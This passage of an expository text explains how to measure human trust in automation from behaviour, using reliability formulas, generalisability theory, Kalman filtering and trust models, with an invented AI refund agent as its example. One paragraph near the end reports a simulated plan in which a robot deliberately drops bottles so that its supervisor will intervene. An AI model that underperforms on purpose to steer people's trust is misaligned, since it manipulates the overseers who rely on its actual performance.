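|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 142 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 67 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 30 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The shop can record fewer days if it spreads them out. If it records every third day, the autocorrelation between neighbouring records falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and 21 recorded days are enough. But collecting them takes about two months, instead of seven weeks for the 48 consecutive days.

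Dependence also affects the estimate of *r*. In the example, supervisors' scores on distant days correlate at 0.2, but their scores on neighbouring days correlate at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, because they also share part of the chance deviation. A researcher who put 0.6 into the Spearman–Brown formula would conclude that three days were enough, but the average of three consecutive days would have a reliability of about 0.29.

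Researchers studying physical activity seem to have made a milder version of this mistake. Hilden, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *How many days are needed?*, used data from 79 people who had agreed to wear an activity tracker every day for about a year. They left out the first two weeks, in case wearing the tracker had changed people's behaviour, and analysed 60 days from each of the 69 people with enough data.

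As earlier studies had done, the researchers first took a single short window from each person, estimated the reliability of one day, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how many days were needed for a reliability of 0.8. They then tested the result by averaging each person's activity within each of two windows at least a week apart and correlating the averages. They repeated both steps 200 times with different windows.

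| Activity | Days suggested by one short window | Days actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light activity | 3–5 | 6 |
| Sitting still | 3–5 | 8 |
| Moderate or vigorous activity | 6–8 | 10 |

For light activity, seven-day windows gave a typical single-day reliability of 0.51. But the seven-day average had a measured reliability of 0.83, which implies a single-day reliability of only about 0.41. Hilden and colleagues suspect the gap arises mainly because days are not independent, some people vary more than others, and people's usual activity changes.

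These numbers of days are specific to this group's physical activity, so we can't use them for checking a software agent, but we can use the same method. Comparing the averages from two separate windows can show whether an average repeats, whereas the formula only predicts that it will.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes only influences that change from one occasion to the next. If the agent starts automatically every morning, that default may raise everyone's reliance by 15 points each day. In the example, the chance error in a supervisor's average falls from 5 points after 16 days to 2 points after 100, but the average is still 15 points too high.

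A default that affects everyone equally preserves their order, but a constant influence that differs between people can be more misleading, because it looks like a lasting difference in trust. Suppose some supervisors always have heavier workloads than others, and that workload and trust contribute equally to the lasting differences in how often they check. The variance between people doubles, the correlation between single days rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the shop needs only 8 independent days to reach a reliability of 0.8.

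The measure seems to have improved, but half of what it reliably measures is workload, so the average could not correlate with trust above 0.71 however many days the shop recorded. To remove the bias, the shop would have to change the workload, compare supervisors with similar workloads, or measure workload and adjust for it.

Averaging can't make a behaviour a valid measure of trust either. A supervisor may open payment records mainly because she needs customers' addresses for letters. Her rate could be very stable and clearly different from her colleagues', because their jobs involve different amounts of correspondence. A reliability of 0.95 would then mean only that the shop had measured letter-writing well.

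Shared influences are also a reason to interpret a stable average carefully. Buss and Craik (1983) develop the idea that calling someone generous summarises how she has tended to behave over a period. On this view, a supervisor's average rate of checking is a good summary of what she tends to do, whatever the cause. Calling that rate her level of trust is a further claim, which needs evidence other than a longer record of the same behaviour.

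### When to report variability as well as the mean

A supervisor who checks half of her refunds every day and one who checks all of them one day and none the next both average 50%. The shop would probably treat them differently, because the second supervisor leaves half of its working days without any checks.

To distinguish the two, the shop can report the standard deviation of each supervisor's daily rate beside her mean. Fleeson notes that people differ reliably in how variable their behaviour is, so variability can be a characteristic of a person in its own right. It makes sense to report it in three cases:

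- when a supervisor's worst days matter more than her usual ones;
- when the mean falls between two patterns of behaviour, as it does for the supervisor who alternates;
- when her daily rates vary by more than chance can explain.

For the last case, the shop needs to know how much variation to expect from chance. If a supervisor handles 20 refunds a day and approves each one independently with a probability of 50%, her daily approval rate will have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 12 points is close to what chance would produce, but one of 50 points is too large to attribute to chance alone.

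The variation expected by chance also depends on the mean. A supervisor who checks 2% of refunds would have a standard deviation of only about 3 points by chance, because her rate has little room to fall. The shop should allow for this before calling her steadier than a colleague who checks 50%. The same problem can arise with rating scales. According to *How Stable, Really?*, people's variability in Fleeson and Gallagher's studies was related to their level of the trait.

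Estimating a standard deviation also takes a reasonably long record. With 16 independent days, the estimate is typically off by about 18%. The standard deviation also ignores the order of the days. Someone who checked everything for three weeks and nothing for the next three has the same standard deviation as someone who alternated daily, but the first person's record suggests that her trust has changed. A plot of the daily rates would show the difference.

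### A procedure for choosing the number

A researcher can estimate the number of occasions from a pilot study, as follows.

1. Decide what counts as an occasion and record the behaviour of a group similar to the people in the main study, under the same conditions. For the refund agent, this might mean 30 supervisors for 30 working days. If people may behave differently because they know about the recording, leave out the first days.
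2. Estimate *r* by correlating scores on days at least a week apart, and average the result over many such pairs. Then correlate neighbouring days in the same way. If the neighbouring-day correlation is *a*, the autocorrelation is *ρ* = (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). With *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, it is 0.5.
3. Choose the reliability *R* that the decision requires, and calculate the number of consecutive occasions:

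   *n* ≈ [*R*/(1 − *R*)] × [(1 − *r*)/*r*] × [(1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)]

4. Collect that many occasions in the main study and check the reliability by comparing two halves of each person's record.

Planning for the lower end of the plausible range of *r* is safer, because a small drop in *r* can greatly increase the number of days needed. If *ρ* is 0.5, that number rises from 28 to 108 when *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.1. A single pair of days from 30 supervisors is almost useless for estimating *r*, since an observed correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.52. Averaging over many pairs narrows the interval, but even with 69 people and seven days each, Hilden and colleagues' estimates for light activity ranged from 0.40 to 0.64.

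For the final check, researchers usually average each person's odd- and even-numbered occasions separately and correlate the two sets of averages. Because each average uses only half the occasions, this correlation underestimates the reliability of the whole record. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* explains that researchers correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, using *n* = 2. In the example with 16 independent days, the halves correlate at 0.67, and the correction gives 2 × 0.67/1.67, or 0.8.

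The odd–even check overstates reliability when neighbouring occasions resemble each other, because each odd day is next to an even day with much the same chance deviation. For the 48 consecutive days in the example, the check would give a reliability of about 0.98, but the true figure is 0.80. Comparing the first 24 days with the last 24 would give about 0.82.

In an extreme case from Diener and Larsen's data, students' wish for company correlated at 0.96 between odd and even days but at only 0.34 between the first and second three weeks. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a study of a computerised test of flexible thinking, also found that odd–even splits mostly gave higher estimates than splits into first and second halves.

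Both comparisons are therefore worth making. If they agree, the researcher can be fairly confident that the average is reliable. If the odd–even figure is much higher, she should first check whether dependence between neighbouring days is large enough to explain the gap. If so, more days or wider spacing will help. Otherwise, people's usual behaviour has probably changed during the study, and a longer average would combine different levels of trust into one number.

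## Deciding which situations to pool

A record of 48 days can show precisely how often a supervisor checks small, routine refunds. To learn how far she trusts the agent in general, the shop also needs to observe her with large refunds, angry customers and cases that the rules don't cover. Whether it should combine these observations into one score depends on what it wants to know, and on whether people who check a lot in one situation also check a lot in the others.

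### Matching the behaviour to the attitude

Social psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to predict behaviour from questionnaires about attitudes. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, report that at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with behaviour by the late 1960s, mostly with discouraging results. In a 1969 review, Allan Wicker found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. He saw little evidence that people have stable underlying attitudes.

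Another explanation, from Ajzen and Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), is that researchers had often compared attitudes with behaviours that didn't match them. Ajzen and Fishbein described every attitude and behaviour by four elements: its action, target, context and time. They found strong correlations only where at least the action and target matched. Psychologists now call the requirement to match all four the principle of compatibility.

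For the supervisor, the action might be leaving a refund unchecked, with the agent as the target, refunds above £500 as the context, and the next month as the time. The question "Do you trust the agent?" specifies only the target. Her answer may therefore be a poor guide to whether she checks large refunds during that month, even if it predicts well how she treats the agent across all her work.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979) showed how much the wording of the question matters in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*. They followed 244 married women in a midwestern American city for two years and compared the women's attitudes with their use of the contraceptive pill.

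| Attitude that the women rated | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

Narrowing the target from birth control to the pill raised the correlation by 0.24, and adding the action raised it by another 0.21. Adding the time raised it by only 0.04, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on action and target. However, attitudes predicted behaviour less well after two years than after one. *Population psychology*, an earlier study of 270 married women, also found that their attitudes matched their intentions less closely when the questions were less specific.

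Ajzen and Fishbein's review compared studies that differed in many ways, so something other than compatibility could have caused their results to differ. A 1995 meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus, which Ajzen and colleagues describe, avoided much of this problem by using eight studies that varied compatibility and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards a behaviour correlated with that behaviour at 0.54, and general attitudes did so at 0.13.

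However, a question can predict behaviour better without being a better measure of trust. A woman's attitude to using the pill during the next two years depends partly on whether she wants a child in that time. Similarly, if the shop asks the supervisor how she feels about leaving large refunds unchecked next week, her answer will depend on how busy she expects to be as well as on her trust in the agent. The specific question may predict her behaviour well because it picks up these other causes too.

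### A general attitude and many acts

The other way to make attitude and behaviour compatible is to keep the general question and measure a wider range of behaviour. In 1931, the psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out that two people with the same attitude may act on it quite differently. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of two people who are equally favourable to the church, one of whom gives it money and the other time. Two supervisors might likewise have the same doubts about the agent, but one checks its payments and the other handles the difficult cases herself. A researcher who logged only checks would conclude that the second supervisor had no doubts.

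Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, tested this approach outside the laboratory. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then gave them opportunities to act on those attitudes over the next eight months. The average correlation between attitudes and single acts was 0.29, while the correlation between attitudes and an index of all the acts was 0.62. With only 44 people, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 0.40 to 0.77, so the study shows more clearly that the index helped than by how much.

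A simple formula shows why an index does better. If an attitude correlates at *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate at *c* with each other, the attitude correlates with their average at:

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Suppose *r* is 0.29 and a researcher averages ten different acts that correlate at only 0.15 with each other. The attitude then correlates with the average at 0.60. If she instead records the same act ten times, and the repetitions correlate at 0.5, the attitude correlates with the average at 0.39. Even a hundred repetitions would raise this only to 0.41. Different acts are more useful because other influences, such as the cost of a donation or the distance to a recycling point, vary from act to act and tend to cancel out. When the researcher repeats one act, many of the same influences are present every time.

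Sivacek and Crano found a similar gain from combining just three measures of behaviour. They asked students about a proposed compulsory exam, then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with the separate measures at 0.34 to 0.43 and with the combined score at 0.60. The combined correlation was 0.53 among students with the least at stake and 0.82 among those with the most. An index may therefore also work better if it covers situations that matter to the people in them.

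In an earlier study of religious behaviour, Fishbein and Ajzen found correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 between general attitudes and an index of 100 acts. But participants reported their own behaviour, so people who wanted to seem religious may have exaggerated both their attitudes and their acts.

The acts in an index also need to represent the range of behaviour the researcher wants to describe. Ajzen and colleagues criticise early studies of racial prejudice for using a single, rather arbitrary act. In one study, white participants watched a black or a white person sign or refuse to sign a petition for longer library hours, and the researchers recorded whether the participants then signed it. Signing the petition depends on much besides prejudice, and recording it more often would not have made it a measure of discrimination in general.

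### Stable over time but inconsistent across situations

In 1982, Walter Mischel and Philip Peake responded to Epstein's case for averaging by arguing that people can be stable over time without being consistent across situations. They studied 63 students at Carleton College, using 19 measures of conscientious behaviour, including attending lectures, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room.

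| | Single observations | Averages over several occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at different times | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Different behaviours | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging more than doubled the correlation between instances of the same behaviour but hardly raised the correlation between different behaviours. Students who attended lectures regularly tended to keep doing so, but their attendance barely helped predict whether their rooms were tidy.

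A combined score could still be useful despite the low correlations. If 19 measures correlate at 0.13 on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for their average. But an average of 18 of them would correlate at only about 0.31 with the one left out. A broad index can therefore rank students fairly reliably by their general conscientiousness and still be a poor guide to who has a tidy room. Much of the disagreement between Epstein and his critics is about whether a researcher wants to know a student's general conscientiousness or how the student behaves in a particular situation.

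Mischel and Peake's measures differed in behaviour and setting, so either difference could have lowered the correlations. Diener and Larsen kept the responses the same and compared students' averages in different situations. Along with their other ratings, the students noted whether they were alone or talking to someone, whether they were working or relaxing, and how familiar the situation was.

| Response | First and last three weeks | Alone and in company | Work and recreation | Novel and typical situations |
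|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Positive feelings | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Physical activity | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Productivity | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Wish for company | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The results depended on both the response and the pair of situations. A researcher could safely pool life satisfaction across all the situations. Pooling physical activity makes sense across novel and typical situations, but makes little sense across time alone and time in company.

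Students' productivity was fairly stable from one half of the study to the other, but the students who felt most productive at work were barely more likely than others to feel productive during recreation (a correlation of 0.16). More reports would hardly have changed this, since the correlation rose only to 0.19 when Diener and Larsen corrected it for measurement error.

They deliberately compared very different situations, so more similar ones would probably have given higher correlations. The averages were also based on different numbers of reports, from about 19 per student when alone to 57 in typical situations, which makes small differences between the columns hard to interpret.

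Across 32 ratings, stability over time had a correlation of 0.81 with consistency across situations. A behaviour that is unstable over time will therefore probably be inconsistent across situations too. It is less safe to infer that a stable behaviour will be consistent across situations, as the figures for productivity show.

### Why more occasions can't replace more situations

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, lets researchers calculate how many situations and occasions they need. In its simplest form, it divides the differences between people's scores into three parts:

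- Differences between persons (σ²ₚ), which appear in every situation. Some supervisors check more than others whatever the case.
- Person-by-situation differences (σ²ₚₛ), which are lasting but specific. A supervisor who once approved a fraudulent claim for a laptop might check every laptop refund but few others.
- Error (σ²ₑ), which changes from one occasion to the next.

If a researcher observes everyone in the same *s* situations, with *o* independent occasions in each, the reliability of the average as a measure of people's general level is:

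*G* = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚₛ/*s* + σ²ₑ/(*s* × *o*))

Observing people in more situations reduces both the person-by-situation variance and the error variance, while observing them more often in the same situation reduces only the error. Suppose the variances are 0.2 for persons, 0.3 for person by situation and 0.5 for error. With 100 occasions in a single situation, the reliability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.005), or about 0.40. With 20 occasions spread evenly over 5 situations, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.06 + 0.025), or about 0.70.

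The effect is easiest to see when the total number of observations stays at 20.

| Situations | Occasions in each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.83 |

A researcher who observed only one situation would see no sign of the problem. Scores on two occasions in that situation would correlate at 0.5, because they share both the general and the situation-specific differences between people. From that correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.99 for 100 occasions. That figure would be correct for checking laptop refunds, but her measure of checking in general would have a reliability of only 0.40.

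She can estimate the three parts from a pilot study in which everyone works in several situations on several days. She puts the scores from each situation on the same scale, then correlates scores from the same situation on different days and scores from different situations. If the same-situation correlations average 0.5 and the different-situation correlations average 0.2, the persons' share of the variance is 0.2, the person-by-situation share is 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2), and the remaining 0.5 is error.

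To reach a reliability *R*, she then needs this many situations:

*s* = [*R*/(1 − *R*)] × (σ²ₚₛ + σ²ₑ/*o*)/σ²ₚ

To reach a reliability of 0.8 in the example, she needs either 16 situations observed once each or 9 situations observed four times each. The first plan takes 16 observations and the second takes 36, but the second may still be less work overall if setting up a new situation takes more work than watching an existing one again.

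### Which situations, and in what proportions

The formula treats the observed situations as a random sample of the situations the researcher cares about. Five kinds of small refund wouldn't be a random sample of everything the agent does, even if she labelled them as five separate situations.

Sometimes the observed situations are the complete set. If the agent handles only five kinds of refund and the shop wants to know only about those, how a supervisor treats each kind is part of what the shop wants to measure. The person-by-situation differences that remain in the average then count as signal, and the reliability in the example becomes (0.2 + 0.06)/(0.2 + 0.06 + 0.025), or about 0.91. The data haven't changed, but the shop could no longer use the score to predict how supervisors would treat a sixth kind of refund.

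People also need to meet the situations in the same proportions. Suppose two supervisors each leave 95% of routine refunds and 40% of difficult ones unchecked. One works days, when 90% of refunds are routine, and the other works evenings, when only half are. Overall, the daytime supervisor leaves 89.5% of refunds unchecked and the evening supervisor leaves 67.5%, although they treat each kind of refund identically.

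To correct this, the shop can calculate a separate rate for each kind of refund and combine the rates using the same weights for everyone, rather than letting each person's workload set the weights. With equal weights, both supervisors score 67.5%. If the shop wants to predict how many refunds will go unchecked next year, it makes more sense to weight each kind by its expected share of the work.

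Pooling can also give a misleading score when trust affects a behaviour differently in different situations. For example, a trusting supervisor might check 10% of the agent's small refunds and 50% of its large ones. A distrustful supervisor might check 50% of the small refunds but process nearly all the large ones herself, leave the agent only the safest, and check 10% of those. If the two situations are weighted equally, both supervisors average 30%. A longer record would not help tell them apart by this score, because both averages would stay close to 30%.

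### When the pattern matters more than the average

Two people can also have the same average even though only one of them responds to the situation. In this invented example, two supervisors each handle 100 easy and 100 hard refunds.

| | Easy refunds left to the agent | Hard refunds left to the agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective supervisor | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Unselective supervisor | 70% | 70% | 70% |

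The selective supervisor uses the agent for easy cases and takes over most of the hard ones. Her colleague takes over at random. If the agent is right in 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and each supervisor is right in 90% of the cases she handles herself, the selective supervisor will end up with about 21 wrong refund decisions and her colleague with about 28. The shop could not explain this difference from the supervisors' average reliance on the agent.

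In 1995, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that such patterns are part of someone's personality. In their theory, each person has a characteristic set of "if-then" relations, which link situations to what she does in them. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp. Some children were especially aggressive when other children approached them, and others when an adult warned them. Two children could be about equally aggressive overall but in different situations, and their patterns tended to repeat over the summer.

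Mischel (2004) argues that much of the consistency psychologists had been looking for lies in how a person's behaviour varies between situations. He and Shoda opposed the view that each person has a general level of a trait and that variation around it is noise for researchers to average away. The selective supervisor, for example, might leave easy refunds to the agent and take over hard ones. She is highly predictable, even though her behaviour differs greatly between the two situations.

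Her profile alone doesn't show whether her pattern reflects functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, or just greater confidence in her own judgement in hard cases.

To find what is distinctive about a person's profile, researchers have to compare it with how people in general respond to each situation. Suppose the shop's supervisors leave 90% of easy refunds and 50% of hard ones to the agent on average. The selective supervisor is then 5 percentage points above average on easy cases and 5 below on hard ones, so her profile is close to the usual one. The unselective supervisor relies on the agent equally for both, but her profile is more unusual because she is 20 points below average on easy cases and 20 above on hard ones.

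A difference between situations can also be due to chance. With 20 cases of each kind, someone who relies on the agent 70% of the time regardless of difficulty would show a difference within 28 percentage points either way about 95% of the time, so the selective supervisor's expected difference of 50 points would stand out clearly. With only 5 cases of each kind, the range grows to about 57 points either way, and the shop could easily mistake one supervisor for the other.

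A profile therefore requires more occasions in each situation than an average does. The reliability of differences between people in how their scores change from one situation to another is:

σ²ₚₛ / (σ²ₚₛ + σ²ₑ/*o*)

With the earlier variances of 0.3 and 0.5, the reliability of people's profiles is 0.375 with one occasion in each situation, 0.71 with four and 0.81 with seven. A plan with 20 situations and one occasion in each therefore measures people's general level very well but their profiles poorly. Researchers who want both might settle for five situations with seven occasions in each, which gives a reliability of 0.73 for the general level and 0.81 for the profiles.

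### A rule for averaging, stratifying or reporting the profile

It is best to score each situation separately first, because researchers can combine separate scores later but can't recover them from an average. They can then average the scores to give each person one score, stratify by comparing people within one kind of situation at a time, or report each person's profile, treating the differences between their scores as a result in its own right.

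| Report | When to use it | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The question is about a general level, and people keep roughly the same order from one situation to another | Which supervisors trust the agent least overall? |
| Stratified scores | The decision concerns one kind of situation, or people's order changes between situations | Who can supervise refunds above £500? |
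| Profile | The differences between situations are the point of interest, and each person's pattern repeats | Who takes over in the cases that the agent handles badly? |

To decide whether people keep the same order across situations, researchers should correlate the scores from each pair of situations and correct for measurement error, as Diener and Larsen did. There is no accepted cut-off. If the corrected correlations are close to 1, a single average loses little information. If they are close to zero or negative, the scores should stay separate. For values in between, an average can still answer a general question if it covers enough situations to reach the required reliability and the report also gives the separate scores.

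An analyst can check whether a person's pattern of behaviour across situations repeats by splitting their record into two halves, subtracting the group's average for each situation, and comparing the results. If a supervisor takes over more hard cases than her colleagues in the first half but fewer in the second, the analyst shouldn't describe either pattern as characteristic of her.

The average should also match the kind of trust the shop wants to measure. The shop should pool over the agent's different kinds of work to measure learned trust and over several systems to measure dispositional trust, but it may have nothing to pool for momentary trust.

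## Following trust that changes during the observation

When a supervisor's trust changes while the shop is observing her, a longer record doesn't always give a better estimate. Averaging over many days reduces chance variation, but it also mixes days when she trusted the agent with days when she didn't. A short window follows the change more closely but leaves more noise in the score.

### Noise and lag

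Suppose a supervisor's daily rate of checking varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example. Her underlying rate is also falling by 1 point a day as she comes to trust the agent, and the shop wants to know what that underlying rate is today.

An average over the last *n* days has a chance error of 20/√*n* points. It also lags behind her current rate, because it estimates her rate at the middle of the window, (*n* − 1)/2 days ago. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared chance error and the squared error from the lag.

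| Window | Chance error | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 8.9 points | 2.0 points | 9.2 points |
| 10 days | 6.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 20 days | 4.5 points | 9.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 30 days | 3.7 points | 14.5 points | 15.0 points |

The best window here is about 10 days. If her rate fell by only a quarter of a point a day, the best window would be about 24 days.

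A researcher looking back over a finished record can avoid this lag by treating each average as an estimate for the middle of its window. That works for a steady decline, but the average will still blur a sudden change.

### Four ways to summarise a changing record

Suppose the supervisor checks 20% of refunds every day until the agent makes a wrong refund, and 60% every day afterwards. This example leaves out chance variation to show the lag clearly.

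If the shop divides the record into ten-day blocks and the error falls halfway through one, that block's average is 40%, even though her rate was not 40% on any day. Block averages suit comparisons between whole periods because no two blocks share an observation. But they lose the order of events within each block and depend on where the shop draws the boundaries.

A moving average recalculates the mean of the latest ten days every day. It gives 24% one day after the change, 40% after five days and 60% after ten. The curve preserves gradual changes, but neighbouring values share nine of their ten days, so it looks smoother than the evidence justifies. An unusual day also moves the curve twice, when it enters the ten-day window and when it leaves.

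Exponential weighting avoids that second jump by letting old observations fade. Each day, the shop moves its estimate part of the way towards the new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (today's rate − old estimate)

With a weight *w* of 2/11, or about 0.18, the result has the same chance error as a ten-day moving average. It reaches 27% after one day, 45% after five and 55% after ten. It reacts faster than the moving average at first, but the old rate affects it for longer.

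The area under the trust curve, which Chen and colleagues credit to the roboticist Munjal Desai, summarises trust over a session in one number. Researchers plot repeated trust ratings against time, join the points and calculate the area below the line. They can then divide the area by the length of the session to get a time-weighted average, which lets them compare sessions of different lengths.

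This measure accounts for how long each level of trust lasted, but not for the direction of change. If one person's trust rises steadily from 2 to 6 over ten minutes and another's falls from 6 to 2, both have an area of 40. Brief reactions also barely affect it. If someone's trust drops from 6 to 2 for one minute of a twenty-minute drive, the time-weighted average falls only to 5.8.

### A slowly drifting level

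A simple statistical model can replace the arbitrary choice of a window with an estimate of how quickly the person's level changes. It has two equations:

levelₜ = levelₜ₋₁ + driftₜ

observationₜ = levelₜ + noiseₜ

The drift is a random step up or down that persists in the level, while the noise affects only one observation. Let *q* be the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise, and let *p* be the uncertainty about the level just before a new observation, measured in units of the noise variance.

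The best weight on the new observation is *p*/(1 + *p*), and this fraction is also the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the next day, the drift has added *q*. Once the calculation has settled down, the uncertainty before each observation is the same every day, so *p* = *p*/(1 + *p*) + *q*. Solving this gives:

*p* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*))/2

Engineers call this procedure a Kalman filter. For a drifting level, it settles into an exponentially weighted average with the best possible weight on the newest observation. One divided by that weight is roughly the length of the filter's memory, measured in observations.

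| Typical daily drift, with noise of 20 points | *q* | Weight on each new day | Memory | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0025 | 0.049 | 20.5 days | 4.4 points |
| 2 points | 0.01 | 0.095 | 10.5 days | 6.2 points |
| 5 points | 0.0625 | 0.22 | 4.5 days | 9.4 points |
| 10 points | 0.25 | 0.39 | 2.6 days | 12.5 points |

When the drift is small, the memory is roughly the noise divided by the drift, or 20/2 = 10 days in the second row. With a weight of 0.095, the latest ten days carry about 63% of the total weight. A plain moving average would need to cover about 20 days to have the same chance error as this weight gives, and about four days to match a weight of 0.39.

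The last column shows the error that the shop's estimate approaches as it records more days. If a supervisor's trust is stable, the shop can make its estimate as precise as it likes by recording for longer. If her rate drifts by 2 points a day, the shop's estimate of her current rate will typically be wrong by about 6 points even after a year, because the early records have gone out of date.

Including past days with the wrong weight can be worse than ignoring them. If the shop applies the weight of 0.095 to someone whose rate drifts by 10 points a day, its typical error is about 22 points, compared with 20 if it used today's rate alone. The opposite mistake adds less error. A weight of 0.39 for someone who drifts by 2 points a day gives an error of about 10 points instead of 6.

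The shop can estimate the drift from a pilot record by comparing days close together with days far apart. The squared difference between two days *k* days apart averages twice the noise variance plus *k* times the drift variance. Neighbouring days typically differ by about 28 points if the drift is 2 points and by 30 if it is 10, a gap too small to detect. Days 20 apart differ by about 30 points if the drift is 2 and by 53 if it is 10.

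This calculation assumes that each day's noise is independent. If a backlog lowers the supervisor's checking for a whole week, the model will treat part of that fall as a change in her level.

### Combining events with quiet behaviour

A supervisor's record contains checks, takeovers and long stretches without interference, and the agent's errors can change her trust. A latent-state model can use all of this by treating trust as a hidden quantity that changes over time and produces the observed behaviour. It needs one rule for how trust changes and another for how likely each behaviour is at each level of trust.

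For the first rule, many researchers use some form of exponential weighting. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a version by Gao and Lee:

*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₙ₋₁ + *sB*ₙ + random variation

Here *B* is the operator's belief about what the automation can do, and *s* determines how quickly her trust follows that belief. The equation resembles the shop's running average, but it describes how the operator's trust changes rather than how an observer updates an estimate. Gao and Lee model self-confidence with an equation of the same form and subtract self-confidence from trust to get the operator's preference for automation.

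This example shows how the two rules work together, using the invented takeover rates from earlier. Distrusting users take over after 80% of visible errors and on 3% of quiet tasks, while trusting users take over after 30% of visible errors and on 1% of quiet tasks. Suppose also that each error has a 30% chance of destroying a trusting user's trust, and each quiet task has a 2% chance of restoring a distrusting user's trust.

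1. Before an error, the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the user is trusting.
2. The user takes over. Her takeover is evidence about the trust she already had, and lowers the probability to 60%.
3. The error may also have changed her mind, which lowers the probability to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.
4. She leaves the system alone for the next 20 quiet tasks, and the probability rises to 69%.

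Most of that rise comes from the assumed rate of recovery. Applying the 2% rule without watching the user would have raised the probability from 42% to 61%, while using only the user's behaviour and assuming no recovery would have raised it to 52%. In a plot of the combined estimates, this largely assumed recovery would look like an observed one.

### Models of people supervising robots

Xu and Dudek presented OPTIMo, an early model of this kind, in 2015. According to *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), it estimates an operator's trust in the aerial robot she supervises, using the robot's performance, her interventions and her occasional reports of trust. It represents trust on a continuous scale and updates a probability distribution over the possible values. Xu and Dudek trained a separate version for each operator. In tests on data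 from a group of roboticists, OPTIMo predicted trust more accurately and responded faster than several earlier models.

Chen and colleagues used a similar estimate to decide what their table-clearing robot should do next. Their trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. After each movement, the model multiplies the previous trust by one number and adds another, with some random variation. They depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was stopped. The researchers estimated both numbers from the 1-to-7 trust ratings that people gave after every movement.

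A second rule converts trust into an expected chance of success with each object, then combines this with the points at stake to calculate how likely the person is to let the robot act without intervening. Participants still rated their trust during the main experiments, but the robot did not use the ratings.

This version of the robot moved the bottles first. Participants stopped it less often at the glass. In the online experiment, they also stopped it at the can 54% less often than the glass-first version, and in the laboratory they never stopped it there. Teams with this robot scored more points than teams whose robot ignored trust, by an average of 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory, where each group had only ten people.

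These results show that the robot made better decisions, but they are only indirect evidence that it estimated trust accurately. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so a fixed instruction to leave the glass until last might have worked just as well.

The estimate matters more in a calculation by Chen and colleagues for a robot that would fail at the glass 90% of the time. The best plan was to reach for the can first, as a test. If the person let the robot continue, it would infer high trust and drop bottles on purpose, so that she would stop it at the glass. If she intervened at the can, it would not drop bottles on purpose. In simulations, this plan scored slightly better than one that maximised trust (−1.33 points against −1.67), but the researchers did not test it with people.

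*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used a simpler hidden state with two values, high and low. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot could try by itself or ask for help, and participants could let it try or step in. The model's inputs were what the robot did, whether obstacles made the task harder, and how the previous attempt had gone.

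For most participants, the fitted model gave a higher probability of intervention when trust was low, particularly on harder tasks. Asking for help on a hard task could also increase trust. Trust estimates based only on behaviour corresponded with participants' own ratings.

One of their assumptions makes the estimates harder to interpret. They recorded every intervention as a bad experience with the robot, reasoning that the person had expected it to fail. An intervention can therefore count both as a sign of low trust and as a cause of lower trust afterwards. If someone steps in for practice or out of boredom, the model may estimate a loss of trust that never happened.

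### Beta models and the machine's performance

Other models estimate trust by counting the machine's successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, proposed one because most earlier studies had taken only a "snapshot" of trust with a questionnaire at the end.

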